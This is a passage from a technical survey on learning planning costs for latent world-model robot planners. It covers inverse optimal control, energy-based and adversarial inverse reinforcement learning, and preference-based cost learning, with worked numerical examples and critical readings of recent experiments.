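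This is awkward for JEPA planners because most of them search with CEM, and a tiny change to the cost usually doesn't change which candidates CEM selects. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the outer loop gets no useful gradient unless the selection step is replaced or smoothed.

### A cost from one video

In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) applied unrolling to a planner with a learned visual state. They first trained a keypoint detector on 108 short recordings of a robot arm holding an object. This network compresses each camera image into the positions and intensities of four points. They then trained a dynamics model to predict the next keypoints and joint angles from the current ones and an action. They finished training both networks before they started learning the cost.

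The inner loop starts with zero actions, predicts the resulting keypoints and changes the actions by gradient descent on the current cost. The outer loop compares the new prediction with the demonstration and updates the cost:

$$L = \sum_t \lVert z_{t,demo} - \hat z_t \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_\psi L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat\tau}\,\frac{\partial \hat\tau}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \psi}, \qquad u = u_0 - \alpha \nabla_u C_\psi$$

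Here $\hat\tau$ is the predicted trajectory and $\alpha$ is the planner's step size. The middle factor comes from differentiating through the dynamics model and the last from differentiating through the planner's update, but only $\psi$ changes.

The three costs tested are all weighted squared distances to the keypoints of a goal image. The first gives each coordinate of each keypoint a weight that stays constant over time. The second uses separate weights for every time step. The third, called RBF after the bell-shaped radial basis functions it uses, blends a few sets of weights smoothly over time, so it needs fewer parameters than the second for long plans.

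Das and colleagues compared their gradient method with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, adapted to the same planner. In simulation, feature matching swung between good and bad solutions, while the gradient method settled on a good one. With demonstrations from the real robot, feature matching found a pattern of weights similar to the gradient method's but performed far worse. The comparison is partly unfair because feature matching's weights were much smaller and the planner's step size stayed fixed. Das and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the step size would have helped feature matching. The gradient method didn't need this tuning because it had fitted the scale of the cost to the step size.

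In these demonstrations, the object moved only horizontally and one keypoint sat in the background. The learned costs had low weights on vertical distance and on the background point, which is sensible for reproducing the movement. But a demonstrator who deliberately kept the object at one height would have produced the same data. A cost with a low vertical weight would do little to correct the arm if something knocked it upwards.

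For the final test, a person placed a bottle on a shelf, moving it sideways and then down. The method learned each cost from one video of this demonstration, and a Kuka robot arm then used that cost to plan ten steps from two starting positions. The table shows the mean squared distance between the final keypoints and the goal for each learned cost and, for comparison, for a handwritten cost that uses unweighted distance.

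| Cost | Learned weights | Start near the human's | Start closer to the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten distance | 0 | 26.96 | 15.76 |
| Constant weights | 8 | 40.99 | 3.61 |
| Weights for each time step | 80 | 6.12 | 3.53 |
| RBF weights | 40 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The two costs that vary over time beat the handwritten one from both starting positions. The constant weights did worse than the handwritten cost from the more distant start, probably because no constant weighting can express "first sideways, then down". However, the successful costs follow a fixed schedule, so if the arm got stuck for a few steps, the weights would still switch to the downward movement at the same time. The test was also small, with one task and one human demonstration.

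### Work since 2025

Much of the recent progress has been in computing the derivatives with less computation. *RapidDOC* (2026) reuses matrix calculations in the backward pass, and learns from demonstrations about as well as slower methods. *TurboMPC* (2026) handles constraints such as the friction limit under a humanoid robot's feet, and is tested by fitting the 18 cost weights of a balance controller to 100 demonstrations. Because these demonstrations come from another planner with the same simplified physics and the same form of cost, a correct answer exists and the learner has everything it needs to find it, neither of which is guaranteed with a human demonstrator.

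*VIGOR-MPC* (2026) trains a network to output cost parameters that depend on the situation, which could avoid the clock problem. The gradient of the imitation error passes back through the planner to the cost parameters, then into the network.

The closest recent work in learned latent spaces, *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026), uses the same mathematics to train a network that proposes plans. It differentiates a planner's solution through a frozen latent world model, but the task cost is given rather than learned. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* learns a cost for a frozen world model from the order of states in the planner's own runs, not from expert demonstrations.

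Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, learn a reward from demonstrations in a latent planner without differentiating through the planner at all. Their system, MPAIL2, keeps Abbeel and Ng's idea that the expert should beat the learner's earlier attempts. It trains a network to give a high reward $r$ to changes of latent state in the demonstrations and a low one to changes in the robot's own stored experience:

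$$\max_r \; E_{demo}[r(z, z')] - E_{robot}[r(z, z')] - \beta \cdot \text{penalty}$$

A penalty discourages rewards that change too steeply. The robot plans to increase the learned reward and adds its new attempts to the stored experience, and training continues. Researchers call this adversarial because the reward network and the robot have opposing objectives.

Han and colleagues trained a real robot arm using demonstrations that contain observations but no actions. In under 40 minutes of training from scratch, the arm learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success, while a standard imitation method that also received the actions reached 12%. But the 82% comes from the best saved checkpoint, which they picked afterwards, and the last checkpoint reached 68%. On block pushing, success fell from 100% at the best checkpoint to 62% at the last, below the imitation method's 94%. They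 say finding a practical rule for when to stop training is still an open problem, so anyone who wanted to freeze the learned reward would have to test many versions first.

When Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, the latent space collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward no longer distinguished demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. Keeping the reward out of the encoder's training avoided this, even though the reward was still being learned. This collapse was in the representation, whereas LeCun feared that learning would make an agent's behaviour collapse.

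### What the method needs to be true

Inverse optimal control assumes that the expert is close to optimal. If the expert in the pushing example means to push by −3 but slips and pushes by −2, the inferred ratio is 1 instead of 3. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require an optimal expert, but it only ensures that the learner does about as well as the expert it learns from. Energy-based methods allow for mistakes but treat those with a higher cost as less likely.

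The dynamics model also has to be adequate. Suppose a push moves the object only half as far as the model predicts, so that $x' = x + 0.5u$. An expert who knows this and has weights (3, 1) pushes by −3.43 from $x = 4$. A learner with the wrong model infers a ratio of 6, and its planner reproduces the expert's push exactly because the error in the cost cancels the error in the model. If somebody later corrects the model but keeps the learned cost, the planner pushes by −4.8. The correction makes the behaviour worse, and testing beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

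*A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) notes that unknown dynamics make inverse optimal control substantially harder, even for linear systems with quadratic costs, because the algorithm has to reconstruct the system and the expert's objective together. Das and colleagues name the visual dynamics model as one of their main difficulties. For the bottle task, they had to add training data from controllers that could already roughly place the bottle.

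Finally, the features have to capture what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs only slightly in every state from the best weighted sum of features, the loss in performance is also small. This result gives less assurance when the difference is concentrated in a few important states. They list staying far from pedestrians among the things a good driver cares about, but the features in their simulator record only the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. No weighting of those features could make the car avoid a pedestrian, however carefully the demonstrator drove.

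## How does energy-based inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a cost?

Inverse optimal control looks for a cost that makes the demonstrated action the best one, so a single slip by the expert distorts the result. Energy-based inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the expert may take any trajectory but is exponentially less likely to take one with a higher cost. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes the states of a gas, with energy in place of cost. A cost fits well if it makes the observed demonstrations likely.

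### Where the exponential comes from

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) bases the method on the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a person can carry a full cup across a room by three routes, which cross the carpet 0, 1 and 2 times, and the demonstrations cross it 0.5 times on average. Many sets of route probabilities give this average. The person might split their trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first route 75% of the time and the third 25%. But each option adds a claim that the average doesn't support, for example that the person never takes the third route.

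The principle is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which measures how evenly they are spread. If $f(\tau)$ is the number of crossings on route $\tau$, we maximise the entropy subject to two conditions: the average of $f$ must be 0.5 and the probabilities must add up to 1. With a multiplier for each condition, $\theta$ and $\lambda$, setting the derivative to zero gives

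$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 - \theta f(\tau) - \lambda = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-\theta f(\tau)}}{Z}, \quad Z = \sum_\tau e^{-\theta f(\tau)}$$

If we call $\theta f(\tau)$ the cost $C(\tau)$, the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{-C(\tau)}$. To find the weight, let $x = e^{-\theta}$. The average number of crossings is then

$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad 3x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

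The positive solution is $x \approx 0.434$, so $\theta \approx 0.83$. Each crossing costs 0.83, and the three routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Because the average feature matches the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the value of the behaviour still holds.

The derivation assumes that actions alone determine the trajectory. If chance also affects it, the formula would make a lucky outcome likely just because its cost is low, so those environments need a modified model. Most latent planners predict a single next state for each action, so the simple form suits them.

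The formula also determines the scale of the cost, which inverse optimal control couldn't do. In the earlier pushing example, the cost was $q(x+u)^2 + ru^2$, so $e^{-C}$ is a bell curve over pushes. Its centre is the best push, which gives the ratio of $q$ to $r$, and its variance is $1/(2(q+r))$, which gives their sum. Suppose two experts both push by −3 on average from $x = 4$, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 0.25. The inferred weights $(q, r)$ are (1.5, 0.5) for the first and (6, 2) for the second.

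This may not be the scale a designer wants. In that example, a hardwired term added 5 for a push of −3, which left the object on a hot plate, and nothing for a push of −2. With the first expert's weights, the −3 push costs 11 and the −2 push costs 8, so the planner avoids the plate. With the second expert's weights, they cost 29 and 32, so the planner leaves the object on the plate. Both experts want the same thing, but the second expert's demonstrations vary less, which makes the learned weights large enough to outweigh the hardwired term, and with no variation the weights would be infinite.

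### Learning by comparison

The cost can also be a neural network with parameters $\psi$. Training raises the probability of the demonstrations by following the gradient of their average log-likelihood $L$. Since $\log p(\tau) = -C_\psi(\tau) - \log Z$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = E_{model}\!\left[\frac{\partial C_\psi}{\partial \psi}\right] - E_{demo}\!\left[\frac{\partial C_\psi}{\partial \psi}\right]$$

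Each training step raises the cost of trajectories the model would generate and lowers the cost of the demonstrations. When the two groups are alike, the changes cancel and learning stops.

With the three routes, the gradient is the model's average number of crossings minus the demonstrations' average of 0.5. At $\theta = 0$ every route is equally likely and the model's average is 1, so a step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.5. The model's average then falls to 0.68, so the next step adds 0.18 to the weight, bringing it to 0.68, and later steps raise it more slowly towards 0.83. Matching the demonstrations' average rules out a cost of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell had to exclude with extra criteria, because that cost predicts an average of one crossing per trip instead of 0.5.

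### The normalising sum

The model's average depends on $Z$, which sums over every possible trajectory. An arm with five possible actions at each of 25 steps has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ action sequences. If the states are few and discrete, dynamic programming makes the sum manageable by working backward from the last step, storing one subtotal per state and reusing it. With 1,000 states, that takes 125,000 terms. But a latent space with 192 continuous dimensions has too many states to list, and with continuous actions the sum becomes an integral. The integral has an exact solution when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Otherwise it must be approximated, usually from samples.

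In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel proposed guided cost learning, which estimates $Z$ from trajectories drawn by a separate sampler with known probabilities $q(\tau)$:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-C_\psi(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for trajectories that the sampler draws too often. On the three routes, the true $Z$ is 1.62. Suppose the sampler takes the first route only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly. Most small batches then miss that route and give an estimate of about 0.63, but each time the route is drawn, it contributes a term of 100. The estimate is correct on average but too noisy to use. Guided cost learning therefore trains the sampler alongside the cost, so that it draws more of the trajectories that the current cost makes likely.

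Later that year, Finn, Paul Christiano, Abbeel and Levine showed that this procedure is equivalent to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. The discriminator has to have a particular form:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{-C_\psi(\tau)}/Z}{e^{-C_\psi(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a trajectory came from the expert. If the sampler takes the three routes equally often, the correct $D$ is 0.65 for the first and 0.26 for the third. Once the sampler matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 for every route, but the cost function inside it still adds 0.83 per crossing, so it can be used after training. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also from 2016, uses a discriminator without this built-in cost. Ideally, that discriminator ends up constant,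 which is fine for copying an expert but gives a planner no basis for choosing between routes.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine published in 2018, applies the structured discriminator to single transitions because whole trajectories give very noisy estimates. It also gives the network a separate term, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Along a trajectory, such terms cancel except at the two ends, so they can change the reward of a step without changing which behaviour is best. Separating them lets the rest of the network recover the true reward up to a constant, but only under restrictive conditions, including deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state.

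### Sampling with noise, and a test on driving

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, avoid the need for a trained sampler. They start from some sequence of controls $u$ and repeat a step of Langevin dynamics:

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\frac{\partial C_\psi}{\partial u} + \delta \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\delta$ is the step size. The gradient moves the controls towards lower cost, while the noise keeps them from settling at the minimum. After enough small steps, the distribution of the controls is close to $e^{-C}/Z$, without any need to calculate $Z$.

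Without the noise, the step is ordinary gradient descent, and the method becomes a nested loop of planning and cost updates, as in inverse optimal control. Xu and colleagues treat dropping the noise as a convenient approximation. It would fail on the three routes because an optimiser takes the first route whenever the weight is positive and the third whenever it is negative. The optimiser therefore never averages 0.5 crossings, and the weight hovers around zero.

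They tested both versions on human highway driving, with 44,000 trajectories from a vehicle in Massachusetts and 96,512 from NGSIM, a public recording of traffic on US Highway 101. The cost was a weighted sum of ten handwritten features, such as distance from the lane centre and difference from the speed limit. The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance in metres between the car's predicted and actual positions.

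| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | NGSIM, after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.023 | 4.919 |
| Laplace approximation of $Z$ | 0.987 | 4.530 |
| GAIL | 0.977 | 2.360 |
| Learned cost, standard control optimiser | 0.786 | 1.874 |
| Learned cost, gradient descent | 0.660 | 2.138 |
| Learned cost, Langevin sampling | 0.637 | 1.860 |

The Laplace approximation replaces $e^{-C}$ with a bell curve around one trajectory, which apparently fits driving badly. Sampling did best on both datasets, though on NGSIM it barely beat one of the optimisers. Replacing the weighted sum with a convolutional network reduced the Massachusetts error further, to 0.572 metres. Sampling is slow because each update needs 64 steps, but when a trained network supplied better starting points, 8 steps did as well as 32 without it.

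GAIL's networks apparently did not receive the ten handwritten features, which gave the learned cost an advantage in the comparison. The experiment also used a known physical model of the car and the true future paths of the surrounding vehicles. Prediction error measures how closely a cost reproduces human driving, but a planner could have a low error and still choose badly in a situation the drivers never encountered. Xu and colleagues constructed six such situations. When the car ahead braked suddenly, the planned trajectory changed lanes if the next lane was free and braked if it wasn't.

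### Compatible futures and desirable ones

LeCun uses "energy" for something else. The energy of a JEPA is low when a future is compatible with what came before. In practice, it is the error between the representation the network predicted and the one the encoder produces from the actual outcome. A planner's cost is low when a future is desirable. If a robot lets go of a plate, a future where the plate breaks on the floor has low energy but high cost, while one where the plate floats into the cupboard has high energy but low cost. An agent therefore needs both a world model to exclude implausible futures and a cost to reject undesirable ones.

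Energy-based inverse reinforcement learning doesn't separate how often experts do something from how much they prefer it, because it fits the cost to frequency. Rearranging the formula gives $C(\tau) = -\log p(\tau) - \log Z$, so apart from a constant, the cost of a trajectory is the negative logarithm of its frequency. Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrations go round a table on the left because the demonstrator started nearer that side, and the cost function has no input for the starting position. The right-hand route then costs $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more, although the demonstrator doesn't care which way the robot goes. If a hardwired heat term adds 2 to the left-hand route, the planner will still go left.

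Comparing the demonstrations only with physically possible alternatives removes part of the problem. Xu and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to actions and uses the known dynamics to turn those actions into trajectories. Neither the demonstrations nor the samples include impossible futures, so the learned cost doesn't have to account for physics. But a possible behaviour can be common for many reasons other than being good, including habit and the layout of the room, and the formula treats all of them as preference.

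### Learning a reward on a real robot

Han and colleagues' system, MPAIL2, uses separate networks for compatibility and desirability. The encoder and the latent dynamics learn only to predict the robot's own experience, much as in a JEPA. Another network outputs the reward $r(z, z')$ and learns to score demonstrated transitions above the robot's own. This is the same comparison as in the likelihood gradient with the sign reversed, except that it uses stored attempts instead of samples from the model and doesn't require estimating $Z$.

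Without $Z$, nothing in the comparison limits the size of the reward. Multiplying $r$ by ten would make the gap between the two groups ten times larger. The gradient penalty prevents this:

$$GP = E\big[(\lVert \nabla r(\tilde z, \tilde z') \rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

The points $(\tilde z, \tilde z')$ lie on straight lines between demonstrated transitions and the robot's own. The penalty is smallest when the reward has a slope of 1 at these points, so it discourages both a flat reward and an abrupt jump between the two groups. The scale of the reward is therefore a design choice, whereas in the maximum-entropy model it came from the expert's consistency.

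The planner searches much as CEM does. In each of five rounds, it draws 512 sequences of seven actions, about 5% of them from a learned policy and the rest around its current best guess. A sequence's score is the sum of its learned rewards plus a learned estimate of the value of what follows. Unlike CEM, the planner averages the best 64 sequences with weights proportional to the exponential of half their scores. The robot replans about ten times a second.

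The robot learned pick-and-place from 10 demonstrations totalling 1,025 transitions. The table gives success rates in eight real-world settings, with three training runs per method in each. In the transfer settings, the robot started from networks it had trained on the same task in the opposite direction. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the demonstrator's actions, was the only method in the table that received those actions.

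| Setting | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, last checkpoint | Without the planner, best | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |
| Pushing right, transfer | 90% | 64% | 14% | 16% |
| Pushing right, from scratch | 88% | 80% | 53% | 26% |
| Pick-and-place right, transfer | 94% | 47% | 16% | 18% |
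| Pick-and-place right, from scratch | 53% | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Pushing, table camera only | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% |

Han and colleagues count 96 real-world training runs. That total matches three runs in each of eight settings for each of four methods that learn by interaction, so only about a quarter of the runs would be MPAIL2's.

Removing the planner from MPAIL2 lowered performance in every setting, and removing the world model as well reduced success to zero. In simulated block pushing from images, MPAIL2, which also trains on stored older attempts, reached 82% success, while a version that trained its reward, value and policy only on recent data never exceeded 4%. A reward trained only on the latest attempts has little basis for scoring the unusual plans that a search can produce.

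One baseline used a handwritten reward and never succeeded on the real robot. In block pushing, its reward was minus the distance from the hand to the block, minus the block's distance from the target line. This result doesn't establish that the learned reward is better, because the baseline also had no world model or planner, and it reached 60% in simulation when it received the block's position instead of images. Nobody ran MPAIL2's planner with the handwritten reward, the comparison that would isolate the value of learning the cost.

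Han and colleagues also checked how well the learned reward tracks progress on the task. In a real run, episodes with a higher average reward ended with the block closer to the goal. However, untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar strength but random sign, because almost any function of the camera image depends on where the block is. The strength of the correlation is therefore weak evidence that the reward reflects the task, though after training the correlation had the correct sign at every checkpoint they examined.

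A more telling test changed the reward's input from the next latent state to the robot's action. Late in training, the rank correlation between reward and true success was 0.27 with the latent state as input and 0.00 with the action. By then the robot moved much like the demonstrator in both successful and failed episodes, so a reward based on how expert-like its actions were could no longer distinguish them. Even so, both versions had the same success rate.

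### Why the last checkpoint is worse

The best checkpoint outperforms the last one in all eight settings, by 4 to 47 points. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because the highest of several noisy success rates tends to overstate that checkpoint's true performance. The last checkpoint better indicates what an operator without success labels would get. It still beats behaviour cloning everywhere except in block pushing, though by only about two points with the mug.

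The reward may not explain the rest of the gap. In simulated block pushing, the planner succeeded in 70% of episodes after 200 rounds of training, compared with 36% for the learned policy alone. After 500 rounds, the planner had fallen to 34% and the policy had risen to 63%. The reward still tracked true success as well as before, so Han and colleagues attribute the decline to the search, particularly its averaging of plans that may be good separately but poor when combined. In a separate real-world run, though, a single plan received almost all of the weight, so averaging is unlikely to explain the decline on the real robot.

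Another explanation is that the experts never lost control of the block, so the demonstrations contain no examples of recovery. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward becomes more and more precise about what the experts did, until the robot can no longer satisfy it. A sufficiently precise reward would penalise recovering a block that has slipped away, even though recovery is desirable. The effect is not inevitable, since in pick-and-place the robot learned within about ten minutes to go back for an object it had failed to grasp, whereas with behaviour cloning it often carried on with an empty gripper.

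### A reward without an opponent

In adversarial training, the discriminator can become so good that the robot gets no useful signal about how to improve. Li, Huang and Su (2025) drop adversarial training in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*. Their method, CDRED, directly measures how familiar a latent state and action are.

It relies on random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each state-action pair into a vector of 64 numbers, which mean nothing in themselves. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those vectors on the expert's data. Its error is small for pairs that resemble the data and large for unfamiliar ones. CDRED trains another predictor on the robot's own experience and combines the two errors. Leaving out a correction for how often each pair has occurred, the reward is

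$$R = -0.8\, b_{expert} + 0.2\, b_{robot}$$

where each $b$ is a predictor's squared error, up to a scale factor. If we let the error be 0.1 for familiar pairs and 1 for unfamiliar ones, there are four cases:

| Familiar from the expert's data | Familiar from the robot's experience | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.06 |
| No | No | −0.60 |
| No | Yes | −0.78 |

The robot's cost is lowest in states the expert has visited, especially those the robot hasn't yet visited. The second term, which favors states new to the robot, matters mostly early on, when the robot is so far from the expert's data that the first predictor rates everything it tries as equally unfamiliar.

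On six simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, CDRED succeeded in 81% to 99% of episodes, compared with 12% to 79% for IQ-MPC, an earlier adversarial method by the same three researchers. CDRED matched IQ-MPC on three of six locomotion and reaching tasks and was more stable on the others. On two tasks, CDRED reached expert-level performance with five demonstrations. Li and colleagues also report that CDRED had far smaller gradients during training, with an average norm of 0.26 on one running task, compared with 344.6 for IQ-MPC. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the two methods minimise different losses and gradient size depends on the scale of the loss.

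No experiment compares CDRED with MPAIL2. CDRED has only run in simulation, it needs the demonstrator's actions, and its demonstrations came from an agent that had already learned each task from a reward. It also lets the value loss train the encoder. Doing so contributed to the collapse of the latent space when Han and colleagues tried it with an adversarial reward, but Li and colleagues report no collapse with CDRED, so the adversarial reward may have been part of the cause. In both systems the reward keeps changing while the robot learns, and even if training is stable, the resulting cost may not be safe.

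Removing the opponent doesn't separate desirable behaviour from common behaviour. CDRED links the two more directly, because its main term estimates how close the robot is to the expert's data. In the table, a clever shortcut that neither the expert nor the robot has tried gets a reward of −0.60, the same as an equally unfamiliar crash.

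## How are preferences and rankings turned into a planning cost?

Preference-based cost learning shows a judge pairs of trajectories and fits a cost under which the preferred trajectory in each pair scores lower. The judge doesn't need to be able to perform the task or assign a number to either trajectory. These comparisons can supply information that demonstrations lack. A cost fitted to demonstrations can fail to distinguish a clever shortcut from a crash because both differ from the demonstrations, but a person who watches both can usually tell at once which is better.

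### From choices to costs

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{-C(A)}}{e^{-C(A)} + e^{-C(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(B) - C(A))}}$$

If $A$ has cost 1 and $B$ has cost 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers $A$. Equal costs give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

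This is the formula of energy-based inverse reinforcement learning with only two candidate trajectories. The normalising sum $Z$ has two terms, so the method needs no sampler or adversary.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. For a judge who chose $A$, the loss is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(C(B) - C(A))}\big)$$

With costs of 1 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose $A$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $B$. Suppose training can change the two costs directly, with a step size of 1. If the judge chose $A$, one gradient step moves each cost by 0.27, to 0.73 for $A$ and 2.27 for $B$. If the judge chose $B$, the step moves each cost by 0.73, to 1.73 and 1.27. The update is larger in the second case because the judge's choice contradicts the current costs. In practice, a neural network assigns a cost to each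 time step, and a trajectory's cost is the sum over its steps. A single answer doesn't show which step the judge disliked, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons.

Only the difference between the costs matters, so costs of 11 and 12 would also give 73%. The learned difference depends on how consistent the judges are. If 90 out of 100 choose $A$, the best-fitting difference is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If all 100 choose $A$, no finite difference fits best, so the difference keeps growing as long as training continues. Agreement among the judges, like consistency among demonstrators, can therefore make the learned cost outweigh a hardwired term, whether or not the judges feel strongly.

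The model also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up how good each moment is. If one clip shows a robot dawdling right beside its goal and another shows a robot starting far away and heading straight for it, a judge may well prefer the second because that robot acts more sensibly. But if the true cost is the distance to the goal at every step, the second clip has the higher total cost, so training on this preference pushes the network to assign lower costs to being far from the goal.

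*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes an alternative in which people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available. When each model learned from simulated preferences that matched its assumptions, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. This comparison measures how much a learner could learn from each kind of preference, but it provides little evidence about which kind people have.

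### Doing better than the demonstrator

In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method works with neural networks and human judges. People compared pairs of video clips a second or two long, a network learned a reward from their choices, and an agent learned by trial and error to increase that reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

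Two years later, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues applied the same loss to whole demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and can learn behaviour better than any of them. Suppose three people carry a full cup across a room and spill 5, 3 and 1 drops. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching would aim for the average of 3. The energy-based method learns only from how the demonstrations differ from the alternatives, so if other ways of crossing the room also spill 3 drops on average, it gives spilling a weight of zero. The ranking shows that 1 drop is better than 3 and 3 is better than 5. Any cost of the form $\theta \times \text{drops}$ that fits this order has a positive $\theta$, so the plan that minimises it spills nothing.

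Extrapolating from a ranking works only if the trend continues beyond the demonstrations. If a judge ranks laps driven at 20, 30 and 40 km/h with the fastest first, a cost that fits the ranking may favour 150 km/h, although the judge never ranked a lap at that speed.

In most of the T-REX experiments, the ranking came from the simulator's true score. Its successor, D-REX (2020), needs no external ranking. It trains a network to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. The noise level therefore supplies the ranking, and the learner extrapolates toward less noise. Both methods, like Christiano's, used the learned cost to train an agent by reinforcement learning. A latent planner can score its candidate plans with the same kind of cost, without further training.

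### A cost for the whole path

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, added a preference-based cost to LeWorldModel. With goal distance alone, two plans that end in the same place have the same cost even if one of them passes through states that no successful run has ever visited. The new cost scores every step of the predicted path and takes the average:

$$S_\psi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_\psi\big(z_t,\; z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_g - z_t,\; \eta_t\big)$$

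For each step, the network $\ell_\psi$ receives the latent state, the change to the next state, the remaining difference from the goal, and a number $\eta_t$ that rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Its output can't be negative.

The preferred trajectory in each training pair is an expert recording. The worse one comes from one of three places.

- The first kind is the same recording with a goal taken from a different recording, which teaches the network that a good path to one place is a bad path to another.
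- For the second, a program adds a little noise to the intermediate latent states and leaves the two ends alone. Distance to the goal can't separate this pair, so the network has to look at the path.
- Huang and colleagues also mine the planner's own failures. After each pass through the training data, the current model attempts 200 tasks in the simulator using goal distance alone. Each failed run goes into a buffer, paired with the expert recording that has the same start and goal.

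The labels come from the assumption that experts do better than corrupted copies of themselves and from the simulator's check for success, not from human comparisons.

The loss is Bradley-Terry with the cost difference divided by 0.2, so a difference of 0.2 gives a 73% predicted probability that the lower-cost option is preferred. The learned cost's scale is arbitrary, so Huang and colleagues rescale the cost so that its spread across a set of candidate plans matches that of goal distance. They then multiply the rescaled cost by a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task, and add it to goal distance.

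Preference training changes both the encoder and the cost, and the table separates the two effects. The last three columns use the same retrained model and differ only in what the planner minimises.

| Task | Original LeWorldModel | Retrained, goal distance only | Retrained, learned cost only | Retrained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96% | 98% | 78% | 99% |
| Cube | 74% | 80% | 69% | 88% |
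| Reacher | 86% | 84% | 94% | 93% |
| Two-Room | 87% | 94% | 80% | 94% |

The full system gains 3, 14, 7 and 7 percentage points over the original on the four tasks. The whole gain comes from the retrained encoder on Two-Room and from adding the learned cost to the planner on Reacher. Used alone, the learned cost does worse than goal distance on three of the four tasks, so it seems to work best as a supplement to goal distance.

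A direct test of the path cost is more convincing. Huang and colleagues paired successful runs with failed runs that ended at almost the same latent distance from the goal, and the learned cost ranked the successful run first in 83% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task. They also added noise to the middle of 200 trajectories per task, and the cost rose in at least 96% of cases. This second result is weaker evidence because the network had trained on the same kind of noise.

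On a real Franka robot arm, success rose from 10 to 14 out of 20 tasks, and collisions fell from four to two. The tasks were short. The arm started from a point in a recording and had to reach the position it had occupied 1.5 seconds later. Huang and colleagues reasonably call this preliminary evidence. Even if the new planner solved all ten tasks that the old one did, two equally good planners would produce a difference this one-sided about one time in eight.

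### Letting time do the ranking

In a successful run, the robot ends at the goal, so later states were probably closer to it than earlier ones. A recording of the run therefore provides a ranking of states without extra work. Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos use this ranking in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. They freeze the world model and the encoder, a pretrained network called I-JEPA. They then add a small network, the adapter, which transforms the predicted state and the goal before the planner measures the distance between them. At first the adapter changes nothing, so the planner starts with ordinary goal distance.

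In DotWall, one of their two test environments, a ball has to get from one room to another through a doorway. To I-JEPA, a ball just across the wall from the goal looks close to it, although the route there may be long. The training pairs correct this by requiring a later state $l$ on a successful route to cost less than an earlier state $e$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$L = \max\{0,\; m + c(l) - c(e)\}$$

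If the margin is 0.1 and the preferred state has a cost of 0.50 and the other 0.55, the loss is 0.05. Once the difference reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

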